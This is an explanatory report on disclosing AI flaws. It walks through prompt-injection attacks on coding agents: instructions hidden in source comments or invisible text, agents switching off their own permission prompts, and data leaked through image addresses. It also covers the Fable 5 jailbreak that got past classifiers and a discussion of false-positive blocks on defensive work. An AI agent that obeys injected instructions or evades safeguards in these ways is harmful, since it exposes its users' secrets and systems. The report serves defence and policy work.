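Many of the AI researchers consulted for the FLARE-AI study did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Even fewer knew about CERT or other organizations that coordinate software reports. Longpre and colleagues partly blame this confusion for the number of jailbreaks that people post on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly". If they are right, some posts that look like full disclosure were made because people didn't know whom to tell.

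The 12 systems also collect very different information. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the form run by the nonprofit MITRE has 53. Someone who finds a flaw affecting Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models would have to fill in 17 or 18 required fields on three forms to report it through all three security programs, and a fourth developer with the same flaw would not be notified.

FLARE-AI is a free, open-source system that replaces separate reporting forms with one. The team designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Anyone filing a report first answers three questions.

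- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions come next. If the third answer is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even sending such material as evidence can be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this. If the third answer is no, the reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The long version has fields for details that developers need but rarely get, such as which version of a model had the flaw and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product.

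FLARE-AI then writes a report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read, and suggests who should receive it. The reporter can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and public databases. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy on a central server.

Coordinating disclosure among companies would have suited Zou's attack, which worked on several companies' models, because one company's fix can expose the others. The survey counted eight of the 12 systems as coordinating with other organizations, including three run by developers, but found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors.

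Wider distribution also lets more people know about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. In 2001, Elias Levy made a similar objection to Microsoft's coalition, whose members could share details with paying clients. FLARE-AI is better in this respect because the reporter chooses the recipients, but sending a report to all of them is fairly close to publishing it.

FLARE-AI is meant to get reports to the right people, which was also CERT's job in 1989. It doesn't oblige a developer to act on a report, and a reporter who wants a deadline has to set one. Longpre and colleagues have tried early versions with security researchers who had real flaws to report, but they have not yet measured whether people report more flaws or developers fix them faster.

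### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* dated 27 August 2026. Transluce handles security vulnerabilities much as software researchers do. It normally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer because the developer is making a real effort. If the flaw may affect other companies' models, Transluce may warn those companies too.

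A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do concrete harm, and the developer can realistically make a specific fix. Universal jailbreaks qualify, unlike most weaknesses in a model's safeguards, because someone could use them to get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Universal jailbreaks don't clearly meet the third condition. Kolter said in 2023 that there was no obvious solution to automated jailbreaks, and a developer that blocks one method may leave many others open. The classification makes sense if a "fix" means stopping the specific jailbreak that Transluce reports. By that standard, OpenAI fixed the training data attack of 2023, though the researchers who discovered it would disagree.

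Everything else is a behavioral flaw, including flattering users, manipulating them and producing hate speech. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. The decision depends partly on whether the developer can and probably will fix the flaw in time, and on whether keeping the flaw secret would protect anyone.

The distinction is sensible. If a chatbot praises every business plan its users show it, including terrible ones, an attacker gains almost nothing from learning this, but a user about to invest their savings would want to know right away. Publication also eases Anderson's used-car problem by helping buyers see which products are safer. Cases in between are harder. Transluce lists the sexual grooming of minors as a behavioral flaw, and a detailed report on how to make a chatbot do that could help an abuser as well as warn parents. For such cases,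 an exception in the policy lets Transluce withhold details that would mainly help people do harm.

Transluce may also withhold some of the prompts it used so that it can test a fix on examples the developer hasn't seen. The same kind of test would have immediately shown that Oracle's 2004 patches were inadequate.

Transluce also sometimes signs a secrecy agreement with a developer in return for special access to a system, and the agreement may prevent it from following its own policy. Such access can reveal flaws that outsiders would miss, but the agreement gives the developer some control over what the public hears.

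Transluce may also publish without warning if a developer has a record of retaliating against researchers or offers no safe harbor (a promise not to punish people who find its flaws). Otherwise, it offers developers up to 60 days' notice, compared with rain forest puppy's five.

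## The Month of AI Bugs, August 2025

In August 2025, independent security researcher Johann Rehberger published a flaw in an AI product almost every day. Most of the products were coding agents, AI systems that read a project's files, write code and run commands. Prompt injection is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot because the agent can act on what it reads. White text on a restaurant's web page might make a chatbot give a bad dinner recommendation, but similar text could make a coding agent send the user's passwords to an attacker.

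Rehberger called the series the Month of AI Bugs. On its website, Embrace The Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), he said that vendors had already fixed many of the flaws and that he would also expose vendors that didn't respond, "to encourage accountability and timely action". (Embrace The Red is his blog.)

Rehberger borrowed the format from campaigns of 2006 and 2007, in which researchers published roughly one flaw in web browsers or operating systems each day for a month. *Month of bugs* lists one on kernels (the core programs of operating systems) and another on Apple's software. Rehberger warned vendors before he published, so his series was a form of coordinated disclosure.

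### How the vendors responded

Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. The table covers 20 of them, so the counts are partial. It leaves out four posts on the code editor Windsurf, two on Google's agent Jules, and three on other subjects. The dates come mostly from the posts, Rehberger's talk that December, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), and a bulletin from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalog of software flaws, which companies use to check whether they need a patch.

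| Product | Reported | Vendor's reply | Fixed | CVE number | Published before fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | October 2024 | No update before publication | By December 2025 | None mentioned | Yes |
| ChatGPT Codex | 10 June 2025 | Closed as "Not Applicable" the same day | Open at publication | None mentioned | Yes |
| Anthropic's file server | By July 2025 | Fixed; another finder credited | 1 July 2025 | Yes | No |
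| Cursor | 30 June 2025 | Fixed; Rehberger credited | 7 July, released 29 July 2025 | Yes | No |
| Amp (3 posts) | 14 June and early July 2025 | Fixed quickly | Before publication | None mentioned | No |
| Devin (3 posts) | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then silence | Open at publication | None mentioned | Yes |
| OpenHands (2 posts) | 13 March 2025 | Acknowledged after a public complaint | Open at publication | None mentioned | Yes |
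| Claude Code | 26 May 2025 | Rated high severity | 6 June 2025 | Yes | No |
| GitHub Copilot | By August 2025 | Fixed on Microsoft's patch day | 12 August 2025 | Yes | Same day |
| Jules, hidden text | February 2024 (model), May 2025 (Jules) | Accepted as a valid bug | Model still open in December 2025 | None mentioned | Yes |
| Amazon Q (3 posts) | 4 July 2025 for one flaw | Fixed | 17 and 29 July 2025 | No | No |
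| Manus | 1 June 2025 | Discussed, without a clear commitment | Unclear at publication | None mentioned | Yes |
| AWS Kiro | 15 July 2025 | Fixed | 1 August 2025 | No | No |

For 11 of the 20 posts, the vendor had released a fix by the day of publication. Rehberger published the other nine without knowing of a fix. Four of the 11 fixed flaws got a CVE number.

The posts are not independent, since the three on Devin describe flaws that Rehberger reported on the same day. Counting companies instead, five had fixed all their flaws in the table: Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft, Sourcegraph (which made Amp) and the company behind Cursor. Another five had fixed none that Rehberger could confirm: OpenAI, Google, Cognition (Devin), All-Hands AI (OpenHands) and the makers of Manus.

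The fast vendors took between 7 and 17 days to produce a fix, where both dates are known, though Cursor's users had to wait another three weeks for the release. Rehberger had given most of the slow vendors at least 80 days, so a 90-day deadline would have made little difference to either group. But vendors knew that he published what he found, and this may have hurried some of them, as it probably hurried Microsoft when L0pht sent it reports.

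### Amazon Q, fixed in 13 days

AWS's Amazon Q is a coding agent that works inside a code editor. It asked the developer's permission before running most commands, but AWS had exempted those that only read information. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* explains that one exempt command, which searches for files, could also start other programs.

An attacker could exploit this by writing instructions in a source file's comments, where programmers normally leave notes for one another. If a developer downloaded the file and asked Amazon Q to explain it, the agent would follow the instructions and run the search command without giving the developer a chance to refuse. The command would then start a program of the attacker's choice.

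The underlying model, Claude, often refused to download suspicious programs, but Rehberger found a way around its refusals. Thirteen days after his report, AWS began requiring permission for the search command, so it did not have to make the model better at refusing.

AWS released the fix quietly. Rehberger says AWS asked him to wait four weeks so it could assign a CVE number, then decided against one because the attack "first requires system compromise". He did not understand what AWS meant, and the objection is hard to reconcile with an attack that only requires a developer to ask about a malicious file.

 

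He complained in the post that customers would not learn of the danger. About seven weeks later, AWS published its bulletin, in which it named his series, told customers to upgrade and thanked him. Publication probably prompted this warning, although it did not produce the patch.

### Hidden text in Jules, open for 18 months

Most programs do not display certain text characters, but some AI models read them as ordinary letters. An attacker can therefore file a bug report that appears to ask for one harmless change but has a second, invisible request after it.

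Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how Rehberger gave Jules a bug report containing invisible text. Jules followed the invisible instructions to add a function, then ran the code. A careful user could have noticed the extra function in the plan Jules displayed, but Jules approved the plan automatically.

Rehberger told Google in February 2024 that its models followed instructions written in invisible text, and Google accepted the report as valid. The models were not very good at this then, but Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, was much better, which made the unfixed flaw more dangerous. In December 2025 Rehberger said that Google had still not addressed it in the model or its API.

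Fixing this flaw did not require a research breakthrough. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Sourcegraph seems to have fixed it in Amp by cleaning the text before the model received it, and OpenAI removes the invisible characters for everyone who uses its models. Such a filter stops only invisible instructions, so an attacker can still put visible ones in a long document that the user will never read to the end.

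### What made a flaw fixable

Rehberger divides these attacks into three steps. The agent reads the attacker's instructions, uses its own permissions to carry them out, and runs a tool without asking for approval. Nobody knows how to reliably prevent the first step, so vendors mostly blocked a later one.

Some vendors added a confirmation step. Copilot, Amp and Kiro could edit their own settings, so an attacker could instruct them to turn off permission prompts. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes how this let an attacker run any command. AWS made Kiro ask before changing those settings, but only in supervised mode, so users who let Kiro work alone did not get the extra check.

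Others closed a path to the internet. In Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, the agent drew a diagram containing an image from the attacker's website and put the stolen data in the image's address. The attacker could then read the data in the website's records. Claude Code had a similar leak because it didn't need permission to run commands that look up internet addresses.

Anthropic's file server, an add-on that gives AI systems access to chosen folders, had an even more ordinary bug, of a kind programmers were fixing long before AI agents existed. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes how the server could allow access to files outside an approved folder if their location began with the same text as the folder's. For example, approving a folder called "tax" could also open one called "tax-private".

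The software developer Simon Willison thought the unfixed flaws were mostly ones that couldn't be fixed without making the tool much less useful. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) called some of the systems "simply insecure as designed". The best example is Devin, which Cognition sells as a software engineer that works unsupervised, and which had unrestricted internet access by default. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger recommended blocking outgoing connections by default and making users approve sensitive actions. Both would help, but a customer who had to approve every step would lose much of the benefit of a tool meant to work unsupervised.

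OpenHands faced the same trade-off. *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (Brennan, 2025), published on the OpenHands blog five days after Rehberger's first post about OpenHands, called a model's refusal "a soft block, not a hard one". Brennan considered user confirmation a stopgap because it limits what agents are good for. He preferred rules on which websites an agent can reach, though he admitted that small startups might not take the time to set them up.

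Willison's explanation works less well for the other open flaws. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* shows that OpenAI's preset list of 71 approved internet domains included one on which anyone could rent a server. OpenAI could have narrowed the list without crippling Codex. ChatGPT's leak also depended on an approved domain that was too broad, and OpenAI did eventually fix that leak. Rehberger proposed fixing one of the OpenHands flaws by no longer loading images from untrusted sites, much as Cursor had to do. He also suggested limiting which computers could connect to Manus.

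These were ordinary software changes, so the way companies handled reports must explain part of the delay. All-Hands AI did not look at Rehberger's report until he complained publicly, and the only contact he could find for Manus was its customer support address. Even Anthropic, which fixed Claude Code in 11 days, had earlier closed his report that a computer-operating version of Claude would download and run malware. It reasoned that the product's disclaimer already warned of such risks, but a disclaimer takes a vendor little effort and leaves users to protect themselves.

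### What changed by late 2026

Some of the fixes did not last. Cursor released its diagram fix in version 1.3, but GCVE (2025) lists another CVE number for the same kind of leak in versions up to 1.6. Sun's first patch for its mail program in 1994 had also failed to end the problem.

In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a code editor based on Windsurf, whose code it had licensed as part of a $2.4 billion deal. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that the new editor still contained flaws Rehberger had described to Windsurf in May. Google then listed data leaks and the running of attackers' code as known issues that it was working to fix. As Willison (2025) pointed out, this made the issues ineligible for rewards, which gave researchers less reason to report new examples.

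The more lasting change is that vendors now rely less on the model's judgment and more on limits that still apply when an attacker has manipulated the model. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic runs Claude Code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach, and runs its Cowork agent in a separate virtual computer. According to tl;dr sec, OpenAI uses sandboxes and network limits for Codex inside the company and requires approval for high-risk actions. A second AI agent approves low-risk actions, so people have fewer requests to read.

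The models have also become harder to fool. In a public challenge that Willison (2026) reported in June, about 2,000 people sent 6,000 e-mails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none got it to reveal its secrets. The result is encouraging, but the challenge tested only one assistant, which had explicit instructions to distrust e-mail. A coding agent, by contrast, has to act on text that strangers write, such as bug reports.

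Researchers kept finding attacks that used that kind of text. OODAloop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes an attack from spring 2026 that worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The attacker only had to put instructions in the title of a proposed code change. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that the GitHub version of Claude Code hid secrets from the commands it ran but not from its own file-reading tool. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files. That August, researchers at the Black Hat conference showed flaws in how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had set up agents in their own projects. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* notes that customers' setups could have the same flaws, because the companies shipped similar default settings.

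A vendor's response still depends on what it counts as a vulnerability. In February 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, reported a flaw connected with Codex to OpenAI. OpenAI reproduced the behavior but rejected the report in April as outside its reward program, and Zero Day Initiative (2026) published the flaw that month without a fix. The group reported another Codex flaw on 2 June. OpenAI fixed this one, and Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) disclosed it with a CVE number on 10 September, a date coordinated with the company.

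## The jailbreak report behind the suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Several companies left flaws open even after Rehberger spent a month publishing them. In June 2026, by contrast, every user of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, lost access within days because of a jailbreak report that researchers at Amazon apparently never published. They had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. When the US government heard about it, it barred foreigners from using the model. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched the model off for everyone.

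Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that use such models to find and fix flaws in important software. Anyone could use Fable 5, so Anthropic added safety classifiers to it. When a classifier detected a request that might help a hacker, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

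Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set them to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this buffer the safety margin. Suppose a shopkeeper asks Fable 5 to check the shop's website for weaknesses. The shopkeeper probably means well, but a thief could send the same request, so the classifier may block both. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

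### Jailbreaks posted without warning

People have posted jailbreaks online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, often without telling the developer first. If a post includes the full prompt, anyone can copy and paste it to carry out the attack. Posting only the model's answers helps attackers less, but outsiders then can't check whether the jailbreak works.

One of the best-known jailbreak posters uses the name Pliny the Liberator. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open models and offered $500,000 in a challenge for researchers who reported new risks. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that Pliny almost immediately announced a jailbreak on X instead of submitting it privately, and claimed to have got the models to help with drugs, weapons and malware.

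Private notice would have achieved less than usual in that case. OpenAI could have improved its next open model, but it could not change the copies that people had already downloaded. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, a new classifier protects everyone at once, so a few days' warning can be valuable.

### Pliny's claim about Fable 5

Pliny gave Anthropic no such warning. Shortly after Fable 5's release, Pliny announced on X that the model was "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny used several AI agents to prompt the model and claimed to have obtained useful information about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it.

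Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but its strongest protection was the classifiers, which work separately from the model. Anthropic said Pliny had only talked the model out of refusing, which people can do with nearly every model. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

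Some of those answers may have come from Opus 4.8, which would mean the safeguards had worked as Anthropic intended. But Anthropic defined a jailbreak narrowly, counting only methods that get past its core safeguards and give real help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Most people would use the word for any method that gets a model to answer a question it was trained to refuse. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and SecurityWeek mentioned no independent test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the model's restriction on cyberattacks as broken.

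Anthropic announced no change in response to Pliny's post. News reports about the government's decision attribute it to Amazon's research instead.

### How Amazon's report reached the government

Amazon began with ordinary coordinated disclosure. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of its release, found the bypass and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because cyberattacks could endanger the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

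According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared the report with officials that night. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

It is unclear whether the government had asked for the test. Herrera and Nolan describe Jassy's remark as almost accidental, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

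Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the danger. Jassy may not have expected the government to react so strongly.

Neither company appears to have published the report. Anthropic showed it privately to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty program and now runs Luta Security, which helps organizations handle reports of flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Her post included the short prompt at the center of the technique, and the press repeated it, so the technique became public while the report stayed private. Fable 5 was offline by then, so nobody could try it.

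### The order of 12 June

The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

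David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to "fix the jail break or de-deploy the model". Business Recorder quotes Sacks as saying that officials then acted "reluctantly". Amodei had argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, so both sides agree that Anthropic knew what the government wanted before the order and did not do it.

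The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology as an export, wherever the foreigner is. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

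Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Congress had not written the powers behind the order for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* nonetheless advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

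The government had other reasons for the order besides Amazon's report. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had also extended access to Mythos to about 50 organizations beyond the 111 that officials had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was asking for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

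Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China of using the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said that officials had never raised Chinese access in their talks. Sacks denied that the order was related to the Pentagon dispute. The jailbreak report probably prompted the order, but the government might well have responded more patiently if it had trusted Anthropic more.

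### What Amazon's researchers found

The researchers gave Fable 5 open source programs with flaws already in the public catalog, and new programs in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it wrote patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so someone who asks for a repair also learns where the flaw is. A good test of a patch usually tries the attack that the patch is supposed to stop. Anyone who sees the test learns an attack that may still work on many unpatched systems.

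This explains why people described the same report so differently. Moussouris wrote about scripts that test patches. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cited sources who said Amazon was worried about "proofs of concept", code that shows how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only that the technique had identified a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

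### How serious was it?

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

This is strong evidence that the answers in the report were harmless, in the sense that an attacker could have got them elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it named the models, so others can check it.

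The test is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. Its flaws were easy enough for weaker models, so it could not show what Fable 5 would do if asked to fix a complicated program with a flaw that only Mythos could find. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but did not say whether anyone had tried it on flaws that hard. Classifiers might have blocked such a request, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

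The government was concerned about what the underlying model could do. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same kind of threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos, and that the government would have to see any model at that level before its release. That is a reasonable answer to Anthropic's comparison, since a small flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model behind them is more dangerous. But the official offered no evidence that this jailbreak gave access to the model's dangerous capabilities. The government had also known about the release in advance and raised no objection, according to a source close to Anthropic, and it had helped to test the safeguards.

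Part of the government's complaint was about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Anthropic may have made things worse by getting a second opinion from Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, because an official regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

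Many security experts opposed the ban. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organized an open letter that nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code the same way, and that the order took a useful tool from defenders while their adversaries' tools kept improving. Stamos said the order set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

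Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, said her fellow signatories had not. Their letter is therefore good evidence that security professionals value such models, but it adds little about how dangerous this jailbreak was. She argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing code, because the prompts were ordinary requests from defenders. She compared the order to a 2013 international agreement that restricted exports of "intrusion software" so broadly that it accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure. She then spent years helping to negotiate exemptions to that agreement.

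Nolan reports a different objection from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who thought AI companies might become less open with the government if they could lose a product by being open. A developer that expects a ban has a reason to keep the jailbreak reports it receives to itself.

### What Anthropic changed

The government lifted the controls in stages, first letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after almost 19 days offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

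The government's requirements were never quite clear. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. Willison quotes an Axios source who thought a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. It did not say how many more, but even a low rate can affect a lot of people. Suppose programmers send Fable 5 ten million requests a day and attackers use Amazon's technique in 1,000 of them. A classifier that catches 99 percent stops 990 attacks. If it also wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, it interrupts about 10,000 programmers, or roughly ten for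 each attack it stops. (These figures are invented.)

Moussouris had predicted that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic did block it, but the fix weakened the model for defenders in much the way she predicted.

The new classifier's benefit is less clear. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and in Anthropic's own tests Opus 4.8 could find every flaw in Amazon's report. An attacker who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same answers as before. The classifier makes a real difference only if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, and Anthropic never conceded that it would.

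Anthropic also opened a program to collect reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service that companies use to receive reports from researchers. It began setting up a team to watch the main channels for such reports around the clock. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, it promised to start putting defenses in place as soon as it confirmed their severity. It named no deadlines for less serious ones.

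The government got earlier access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so its experts can test both before release. Anthropic also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, let them test its new safeguards, and provide computing power and staff for joint research. Some of this expanded the testing work that the company had done with the government for nearly two years. Anthropic had also begun strengthening the safeguards before anyone complained, doubling the number of people working on them in the month before launch.

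The classifier is the clearest case of outside pressure changing what an AI developer did. On 12 June Anthropic saw no reason to withdraw the model over a narrow jailbreak. By 30 June it had trained a classifier to block behavior that it still described as routine defensive work. Without the order, it probably would not have accepted the additional false alarms. But the pressure came from a government that could take the product off the market. No finder had threatened to publish, and nobody had shown that the jailbreak had harmed anyone. Microsoft's reforms, by contrast, followed worms that had already hit its customers.

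### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had argued about severity without an agreed way to measure it. Software companies have had one for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a similar system for jailbreaks that help with hacking, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores each jailbreak on four axes.

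| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a big saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks and targets it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
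| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The sum of the scores puts a jailbreak on one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic cannot lower the level afterwards, but it can raise it, for example if the jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software or will take a long time to block.

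Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is informational whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used program that records what other software does, which became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and attackers would gain nothing.

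By this reasoning, the technique in Amazon's report would presumably be CJS-0 too, since weaker models could find the same flaws. The scale would have helped Anthropic make its case more clearly, but it would not have settled the argument with the government, because they would still have had to decide whether to score the answers Amazon got or the best answers the technique could produce. Anthropic's definition includes the abilities a jailbreak unblocks, so a proper score would require testing the technique on harder problems.

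Comparing each jailbreak with the tools already available has another weakness. Suppose five companies release equally powerful models and someone jailbreaks all of them. Each company could say that its jailbreak adds nothing because attackers can use the other four models. All five could rate their jailbreaks CJS-0, even though attackers are much better off than before. The comparison is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is little help in judging whether the total danger is acceptable.

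The discoverability axis also gives researchers a reason to publish, which Anthropic may not have intended. The company plans to match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. A jailbreak that a researcher reports privately and keeps secret scores zero on this axis, while one posted on X gets the full score and could move up a level. Klaus claimed in 1994 that companies judge a flaw's urgency by how many people know about it, and the scale includes that factor. The higher score is accurate because a public jailbreak is more dangerous, but a researcher who feels ignored could conclude that posting would get a faster response.

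### Reporting and adoption since July

Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon's cloud company, AWS, welcomed it as a "first structure" in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* and said that Amazon's testers had helped improve Fable 5's protections. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supported a shared scale, arguing that companies need one to set priorities when they can never fully solve a problem. No other developer appears to have adopted Anthropic's scale so far.

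A scale is useful only if reports reach the people who can act on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argued on 3 August that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. They want rules like those for coordinated disclosure of software flaws, and think companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. Companies can usually block a particular prompt, as OpenAI did with the training data attack, but other prompts often still work.

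*From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes how hard it can be to report a jailbreak. In August 2025, its author was building systems to monitor AI models and found a universal jailbreak that worked on models from more than one company. Transluce treats this kind of safeguard failure as a security vulnerability. The author began reporting it that September, but only "where I could find a disclosure pathway". The published account describes the jailbreak in general terms and omits the prompt, but the author still worried that it might help someone reconstruct the attack.

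Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it through Anthropic's HackerOne program, but the program covers only Fable 5 and only hacking. If the jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder would still have to work out how to reach the other companies. The US government is setting up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities under an executive order of 2 June, and Axios expects it to sort jailbreak reports as well. Anthropic has agreed to take part. The clearinghouse could become something like CERT for AI developers, though Axios also noted doubts about whether the administration still has enough cybersecurity experts to run it.

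## What the software and AI cases share and where they differ

If the US clearinghouse starts sorting jailbreak reports, it will have a harder job than CERT had in 1989. CERT could hold a report until the vendor had a patch, then tell everyone to install it. Many jailbreaks have no known fix as final as a patch. The table compares the main cases on this and five other factors that affect what publishing a flaw can achieve.

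| Case | Did a lasting fix exist? | Who bore the harm? | Who could punish delay? | Agreed measure of severity? | Risk to the finder | Cost of the fix to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and SCO, 1994 | Yes, though Sun needed several attempts | Customers | Customers who read Bugtraq | None | No legal threat reported | Installing hurried patches |
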